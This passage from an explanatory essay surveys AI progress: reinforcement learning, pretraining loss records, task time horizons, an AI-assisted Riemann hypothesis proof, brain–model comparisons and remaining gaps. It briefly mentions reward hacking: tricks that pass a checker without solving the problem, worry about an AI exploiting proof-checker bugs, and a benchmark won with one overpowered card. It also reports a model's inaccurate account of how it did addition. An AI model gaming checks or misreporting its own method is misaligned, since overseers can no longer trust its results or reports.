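Here yᵢ is one attempt, p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave it, rᵢ is its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and r̄ is the average reward. If two of eight attempts are right, r̄ is 0.25. Training then pushes the probability of each right attempt up with a weight of 0.75, and that of each wrong attempt down with a weight of 0.25.

If all eight attempts fail, every term is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore starts with text prediction, which produces a model that sometimes succeeds. The checker tests only the result, so a solution that no person would have thought of gets the same reward as one from a textbook, but so does a trick that passes the check without solving the problem.

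The last step is to give the model more time. A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, which may be too little for a hard problem. But each token becomes part of its input, so it can build on intermediate results. To multiply 4,817 by 236, for example, it can write 963,400, 144,510 and 28,902 (4,817 times 200, 30 and 6), then add them to get 1,136,812. This replaces one difficult prediction with several easy ones. Reinforcement learning makes such chains longer and more useful, since attempts that check a result or try a second method tend to earn more reward.

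In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss from text prediction. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, while the later reasoning model o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of its four measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of setting. If that is right, some of the gains from this training are limited to tasks similar to those used in training.

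### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known case for scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and saw that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Eventually a more general method overtook these programs by using much more computation. In chess the general method was massive search, and in Go it was search combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning displaced hand-built knowledge of vocal tracts and edges.

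Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it do best in the long run. Search and learning are the two that seem able to use any amount. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover those contents for itself.

This argument against copying human thought rests on a track record. That record is a good reason to favor general methods over hand-built ones, but a much weaker reason to think that any particular general method will reach AGI. The successful methods have also involved human design. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was a clever invention that made scaling far more effective than it had been with earlier designs.

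Sutton doesn't consider language models a clear example of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computation, but said they also take in a great deal of human knowledge. He thinks an intelligent system needs to learn what will happen, whereas language models learn what a person would say. He also argues that they have no real goal and don't learn from the consequences of their actions while in use. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the lesson.

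Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly answers this criticism, because the model acts and the outcome changes its weights. But Transformer notes that most of what current models know still comes from human text, and that their weights stay fixed once training ends. Several well-funded start-ups are trying to build systems without those limits.

### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders could only guess whether text prediction was still improving at the leading companies until November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models. All were measured before reinforcement learning, on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are ordinary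 losses per token, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Chinchilla's 1.94 isn't comparable, because it was measured on different text.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, analysed the record of pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, the loss would fall more and more slowly if the budget grew steadily, so something besides steady growth must explain the acceleration.

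It may reflect a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Fixing the problem around March 2026 gave it the benefit of two years of ordinary research at once, with spare computing power for still larger runs. The record fits this account fairly well. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between must have come almost entirely from later training. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens.

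The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, so it is weak evidence about the long-run rate. But it does count against the idea that text prediction had no room left to improve, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss of Anthropic's models has been falling too, according to the curve its chief science officer published in December (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

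It's harder to say which abilities a model with a given loss will have. Broad capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's losses. In *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the Swedish news site Techkoll reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, which the loss doesn't measure.

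Progress on the indexes has also accelerated at times. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), looked at the companies separately and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off gain from large-scale training in reasoning, at different times. If so, the two accelerations don't form a single trend that keeps getting steeper.

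### How long a task can AI agents finish?

METR also measures ability by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. According to a review on emptysqua.re, METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

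The time horizon has grown faster since. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 5.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about 12 hours, after METR corrected an initial estimate of 14.5. Growth from two seconds to 12 hours is a little over fourteen doublings in seven years, or one every six months. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. That is about the most METR's tasks can measure, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or longer. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned on METR's behalf that measurement is becoming more difficult, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

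Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that this growth is exponential. In February 2026 they fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that its turning point, after which gains shrink, had already passed. But Claude Opus 4.6 roughly doubled GPT-5.2's horizon that same month, and Mythos Preview went further in the spring. The turning point wasn't where they put it, though an S-curve may still fit in the long run, since the early part of one looks much like an exponential.

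A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. Those tasks are also well specified and easy to score, which a lot of work isn't. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace a day and a half of anyone's work.

Written reasoning accounts for much of the length of the tasks that models can complete, but networks have also improved at working without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested an OpenAI model that had to answer immediately, without a written chain of thought. Its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the model solved so many of the tasks that the estimate is rough. An earlier forecast, based on the same tasks and data up to April 2026, was that models would reach 30 minutes only around the end of the decade.

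### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of this approach so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis places all of them on a single vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a smooth estimate by much more than √x.

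Claude had failed at the same problem in August. According to Anthropic, a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. The staff member mostly sent encouragement. Claude combined several earlier results by mathematicians into a proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

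That was a large improvement, but it didn't mean that two-thirds of the proof was done. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line, as a limiting proportion, would allow infinitely many rare exceptions. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to the full result.

The November proof took a different approach and involved an expert throughout. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of about six weeks. By Alpöge's account, he planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

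The argument is derived from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the hypothesis for certain curves. Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a function that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a triple zero, there can be at most 333 points. Mathematicians normally detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. The new proof imitates the repetition with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, a choice Alpöge singles out as astonishing.

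So the proof doesn't show what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge chose the direction. Nobody can tell from this one case whether a weaker mathematician, or none, would have been enough. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) places the proof at the end of a six-month run of AI results, in which OpenAI's models settled an old conjecture of Paul Erdős, solved the Navier–Stokes problem and produced 706 significant results in a single release.

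Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. No one could have read it all, but within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis it used. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

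Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, a risk that had grown during the year. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner therefore built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs, and the community used it on Alpöge's files.

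People can know that the proof is correct without understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of AI. Its 22 November version still relies on thirteen intermediate statements that it doesn't prove.

### From mathematics to everything else

Writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, thinks the methods behind the proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams says the methods might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. In that case, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

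Both could be right, because a wedding plan is hard to test. In mathematics, an automatic checker can easily score a model's answers during training, as many times as the developer likes. During use, it lets the model easily discard hundreds of bad ideas, as Claude did in August. A wedding happens once, months after the planning, and the guests may disagree about how it went. Developers can ask people or other models to grade the plan, but those grades are slower or less reliable, and training on them favours whatever impresses the grader.

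Still, Lean can check only whether a step follows from earlier ones, not whether an idea is worth a week's work. Claude made some good choices that Lean couldn't check, including the length of the chain. Training that scores only finished answers can apparently also improve a model's judgement about the unscored steps that lead to them. That judgement might carry over to law, management or teaching, where even finished answers can't be scored reliably, but a theorem is poor evidence for or against this.

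Under at least one definition of AGI, the proof would not change a model's score either. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

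## Do networks trained on human writing think as people do?

Nobody designs a scaled network to work like a mind, but it may end up working like one. On one view, text is a record of people thinking, so a network that learns to continue it well enough must pick up some of that thinking. On the other view, many different processes could produce the same text, and a network learns whichever is easiest for it to learn. In the terms Zanichelli and colleagues use for brain models, training would turn a simulation into something closer to an emulation if the first view is right, but the network would remain a simulation if the second is.

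### Predicting brain activity from a language model

The best-known evidence of similarity comes from brain recordings. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with people who had read sentences or listened to stories while researchers recorded their brain activity. They gave each model the same text and recorded its units' activity. For each spot in the brain's language areas, they fitted a weighted sum of the units' activity to part of the brain recordings, then used those weights to predict the rest. A model's score was the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach with such noisy data.

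The best model overall was GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. It scored close to 100% on two of the three sets of recordings and 32% on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher, and Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is tuned for prediction.

The 100% is measured against ceilings of only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. Even the highest, a correlation of 0.32, accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recorded signal (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The score leaves out the other nine-tenths, which is noise or activity that differs from person to person.

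A more serious problem is that a model can score well for reasons unrelated to language. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings. The earlier study had shuffled the sentences, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor whose only input was which sentences were neighbours, and it beat GPT2-XL. In the main dataset's two experiments, it accounted for about 82% and 63% of what GPT2-XL had explained.

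When the researchers kept whole passages apart, most of GPT2-XL's remaining success came from the length of each sentence, its position in the passage, and a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context. Word senses and sentence structure added a little. Other researchers have also found that strict controls remove most of the apparent matches. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), only 67 of 432 results held up against matched controls.

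### Does the match grow as models improve?

The match between language models and the brain's language areas seems to grow at first and then level off. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight models at 34 points during training, holding out whole topics or stories. The match peaked after about 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of training, and then stayed level or declined. It rose along with the models' grasp of grammar. Their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving long afterwards, with little effect on the match.

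Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that models with 3 billion weights predicted the brain activity of nine listeners about as well as models with up to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. Compressing the models, by storing the weights less precisely or deleting some of them, damaged their handling of grammar and discourse but mostly left the brain predictions intact, which would be surprising if the predictions depended on the models processing language as the brain does.

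The most suggestive recent result is a match between the order of a language model's layers and the timing of brain responses. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) used magnetic recordings, which track much faster changes in brain activity than brain scans do, from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. A model's early layers best matched the brain's response soon after a word began, and its deeper layers matched later responses. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Untrained networks showed no such order. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest, which could easily be chance, to 0.96 in the largest, though the gains tended to level off.

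Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share a "computational path". The evidence that they process language in a similar order is good, although each correlation is calculated from only nine layers. But some of that order may come from the task, because any system that works out what a sentence means has to identify the words before it can combine them.

Larger language models match people less well when researchers use the models' predictions instead of their internal states. People read a word more slowly when it is surprising. The standard measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word, and training reduces this same quantity. Up to about 2022, better models predicted reading times better, but the relationship has since reversed, as Oh and Linzen describe in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025).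 *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the best predictions come from models that behave much like simple counts of short word sequences. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found that larger models also predict brain scans less well.

These results can all be right. A model's internal state contains thousands of numbers, and the fitting procedure can pick out those that match a human brain and ignore the rest. But a prediction is a single number per word, so anything the model has learned that a reader hasn't will worsen the fit.

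### Why a good prediction doesn't show a shared mechanism

Untrained networks have random weights and have learned nothing about language, yet Schrimpf and colleagues found that they predict brain activity well above chance. Feghhi and colleagues traced how this happens in GPT2-XL. One step in the network makes the units' average activity slightly positive for every token, so their summed activity over a sentence grows with the number of words. Brain activity also varies with sentence length, so the two are correlated. This correlation shows only that the network and the brain received the same sentence.

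The same can happen with richer information, such as a sentence's topic. If a brain and a model both register that a sentence is about cooking, the state of one will help to predict the state of the other, even if the model relied on the word "onion" and the person imagined a kitchen. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a match across languages but notes that shared information doesn't establish that the two systems computed it by the same steps.

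A better test is to disable part of a system and see which abilities it loses. People whose brain damage is confined to the language areas can lose language and still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. Han, Andreas and colleagues tried something similar on six language models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They used 46 tasks from four areas that involve largely separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of the model's neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a slightly different problem. Accuracy on other tasks in the same area fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% for tasks in other areas. Disrupting the language neurons hardly affected reasoning.

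This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it concerns reasoning as well as language. But many of these tasks have never been done in a brain scanner, so the sorting into four areas is partly an educated guess. A similar division of labour also doesn't mean that each part works in the same way.

Han and colleagues suggest that this organisation tends to arise in any system that has to solve varied problems, because keeping different kinds of computation apart stops them from interfering with each other. They don't think the models copied it from people. If they are right, some of the likeness between networks and brains comes from the problems both face and would appear without any human text.

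### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, aimed to predict people's behavior rather than their brain activity. They took Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments written out in plain language, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In one common type of experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, and the model predicts the next choice from the earlier choices and winnings.

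Nature published the work in 2025. On people whose data Centaur hadn't seen, its average error (−ln p again) was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the choice a person made. Centaur also worked when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, for example replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

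Plain Llama came close to the specialised models after training on general text, which suggests that ordinary writing contains a lot of information about how people choose.

Critics mostly accept the predictions but object to the claim that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because Centaur offers no mechanism and could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues looked for differences between Centaur's behaviour and people's. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could repeat hundreds.

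The critics are right that predicting people's choices doesn't show that Centaur works the way people do. The two counting programs in Soar and ACT-R had already shown that different internal organisations can give the same answers, and data on 10 million choices don't remove that difficulty. But Centaur could still help psychologists find what they have yet to explain, by predicting choices that no existing theory predicts.

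### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also trace a calculation inside a model, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A single neuron in such a network usually has many unrelated roles, so the team trained a substitute network whose units, called features, more often represent one recognisable thing. They traced which features influenced which, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

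Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once:

1. One path handles approximate size. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path handles only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5", which the model has memorised.
3. Later features combine the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

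The rough path's estimate can be off by three without changing the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from 95 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5.

Most people learn a different method at school. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They can't finish adding the tens until they have the carry. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got its answer, it described this schoolbook method. By their account, the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and separately learned to calculate in whatever way gave right answers during training.

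So a model that learns from human text can give a human explanation for an answer it reached by a different procedure. People resemble such models in some ways, though. They too estimate and know single-digit sums by heart, and psychologists have often found that people give confident but mistaken accounts of their own thinking.

Other calculations in the same model look more like human thinking. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin, though it also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, they found features for a possible rhyme active before the model began the line. Nobody knows how common each kind of calculation is, because the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter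 of the prompts they tried.

Reasoning models do much of their work in written steps, which can follow a human procedure even when the computation behind each step doesn't. A model multiplying two numbers may write out the school method while using something like the two paths above for each small sum. Some written reasoning even reads like a discussion among several people.

### Different mistakes, different memories

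Language models make some human mistakes less often than people do, which suggests that they don't reproduce human thinking. Readers stumble over "The old man the boat" because they take "man" as a noun and have to start again. Models rate the words that cause this trouble as only mildly unlikely. People also sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearby "table" interferes with their memory of the subject. Models make this error much less often. Oh and Linzen attribute these differences to memory. A typical language model has exact access to every earlier word in its input, and it retains far more facts and phrases from training than any reader remembers.

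Models also make mistakes that few people would. In 2024, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A careful person would also decode familiar sentences faster, but anyone who can shift letters can decode unlikely sentences too. GPT-4 was apparently relying partly on patterns in what people tend to write. The researchers found the same tendency in o1, an early reasoning model, although it did much better overall.

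A model that doesn't make the errors people make may only be doing what people do with a better memory, but the cipher errors suggest that it is doing something different.

### How much text does a model need?

Children learn to talk from far less language than models receive. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, according to Oh and Linzen, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on as many as 15 trillion tokens. A child would need more than a million years to hear or read that much text at the same pace.

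Results from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train models on 100 million words or fewer, show that a network can learn a good deal of grammar from so little text. Meaning and facts about the world are harder to learn. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of six months and three years. As the data grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and world knowledge they gained less than models trained on artificial text.

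A transcript leaves out much of what the child had to learn from. *Are BabyLMs Second Language Learners?* (2024) points out that children hear language while communicating with someone, and usually while seeing, hearing or touching what it is about. They also start with a brain shaped by evolution. Llama 3, in turn, gains knowledge of law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages that no 12-year-old has, so the two aren't learning the same thing. Even allowing for these differences, a gap this large makes it unlikely that the two learn in the same way. It is weaker evidence of how they think afterwards, since different ways of learning can lead to similar results.

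### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe large models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They think it is a mistake to treat the models mainly as intelligent agents. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 restatement by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, compares them with libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, the question of whether a model thinks like a person is somewhat misplaced, as it would be for a library.

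This fits much of the evidence, explaining why a model can recite the schoolbook method without using it, why Llama learned so much about human choices from ordinary text, and why these systems need so much writing. It fits less well with reinforcement learning, in which a model's own successes and failures change its weights. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 builds on Stepanov's earlier method, but nobody had written down the proof itself for Claude to pass on.

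The comparison with markets better explains how networks could produce new results, since a market can arrive at a price that none of the traders knew. Either way, calling something a technology doesn't limit what it can do. A cultural technology that performed the full range of human intellectual tasks would still count as AGI under most definitions.

### AlphaZero and learning without human examples

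Some AI systems have become better than people at some tasks without learning from anything people wrote. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of each game and started by playing at random. Within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go.

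AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to look ahead, and it usually finds better moves than the network alone would. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way, and training then adjusts the network to better predict the search's moves and the game's result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

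It needed about 44 million practice games before it could beat Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000.

AlphaZero shows that a machine can surpass people without imitating them, at least in a board game. Yet in 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its chess network had learned many concepts that human players use, such as king safety, although it had never seen a human game. As with the division of labour in language models, the similarity must have come from the problem the network was trained to solve.

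Its method was general enough to learn three games, but each game needed its own trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

Games are also unusually suited to this kind of learning. The rules are exact, a computer can easily play millions of games, and it is always clear who won. Even random play sometimes produces a win, so a network has something to learn from at the start. In mathematics, random attempts would almost never produce a proof of anything interesting, so developers begin with a network already trained on human mathematics. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2025 model R1-Zero to reason without human examples of worked reasoning, but the model had first learned to predict text.

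Better exploration might one day get around this in mathematics, where the rules are as exact as in chess, but it can't for knowledge about people. A program that talked only to itself might invent a usable language, but it would never learn that the French word for "bread" is *pain*.

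## What do scaled networks still lack, and does more scale supply it?

Several people who helped create modern AI think scaled language models lack something that more scale won't supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, said while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling has given way to another age of research, "just with big computers". The publication Transformer, which reports both remarks, also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who sees about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

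Critics disagree about what scaled networks lack. They most often name lasting memory, learning from a few examples, an understanding of the physical world, and reliable reasoning with rules. Models improved a great deal at some of these during 2026, though scale was only part of the reason.

### Ten abilities, scored separately

The 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues is useful for finding gaps because it scores each ability separately. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists built from about a century of test results. When people who score high on one test also tend to score high on another, researchers infer that both tests draw on a shared ability. Repeating this over many tests produces a tree of broad abilities that branch into narrower ones.

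Hendrycks and colleagues divide each broad ability's ten points among its branches. For storing long-term memories, four points go to linking things, such as a name and a person met yesterday. Three go to remembering the gist of a story or film, and three to exact recall. The paper gives sample questions instead of a fixed exam, and anyone can mark the answers by hand.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
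|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points GPT-5 missed are more informative than its total. It got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, and none for adaptation or for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube. Adaptation is tested with the Wisconsin card sort, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule, hear only "right" or "wrong", and have to notice when the rule changes.

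*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the scores lets excellence in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, another common kind of average, would give GPT-5 zero because at least one of them is zero. That seems too low for a model with full marks in mathematics, but 57% is too high if most jobs need the missing ability.

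The test also measures breadth more than flexibility. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, it doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to unfamiliar conditions, which many critics think networks can't do. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and newer tests cover several of its weakest areas.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience after the main training has ended. People usually get better at a new job over the first few months. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so without outside help it would be no better at the job on its hundredth day than on its first.

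Developers could keep adjusting the weights, but old skills depend on the same weights, so the network may lose them as it gains new ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. In most agents, the surrounding software instead saves notes that the model writes and adds them to the model's input later.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of whether such notes help. A model plays the same board game repeatedly, taking notes as it goes. Players explore a wilderness and overcome obstacles, almost entirely by using cards. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it needs very little spatial reasoning, a known weakness of models that could have confused the results.

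Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence that any model was learning. Scores didn't improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below those of expert players. GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, but Epoch AI explained in October that the model had relied on a single overpowered card, which the test now bans.

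The result changed within months. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

This differs from the more familiar kind of progress, in which a company releases a new model that is better from the start. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That could happen even if no model learned anything from its own games.

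ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* covers much longer tasks, in which an agent gets feedback such as failed tests and experimental results. The agents' average performance closely followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against experience on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of experience brings a similar gain in the middle of such a curve and a smaller gain later. Across model generations, the speed of learning doubled roughly every three months.

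This gap has narrowed quickly, but the weights still don't change in EBR-bench. Models have instead become better at writing useful notes and acting on them. Notes work for facts and strategies that people can put into words. They are probably much worse for skills such as judging the tone of a client's email, which people pick up from hundreds of cases without being able to say what they learned. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their test to avoid rewarding "compensatory strategies", and notes may be one of these, though an employer might not care as long as the notes work.

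### Learning from a few examples

A writer for Transformer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the writer would have driven 1,500 miles while learning, so the cars' road mileage is about 130,000 times as much. This comparison understates the writer's experience, because they had already spent many years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do.

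Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to reduce that advantage by assuming very little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can solve every puzzle without training, but not that a typical person could solve them all.

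Models took longer to manage this, then improved suddenly. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. That December, an early version of the reasoning model o3 solved 87.5%, using an enormous amount of computation. ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, came out in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on it in February 2026.

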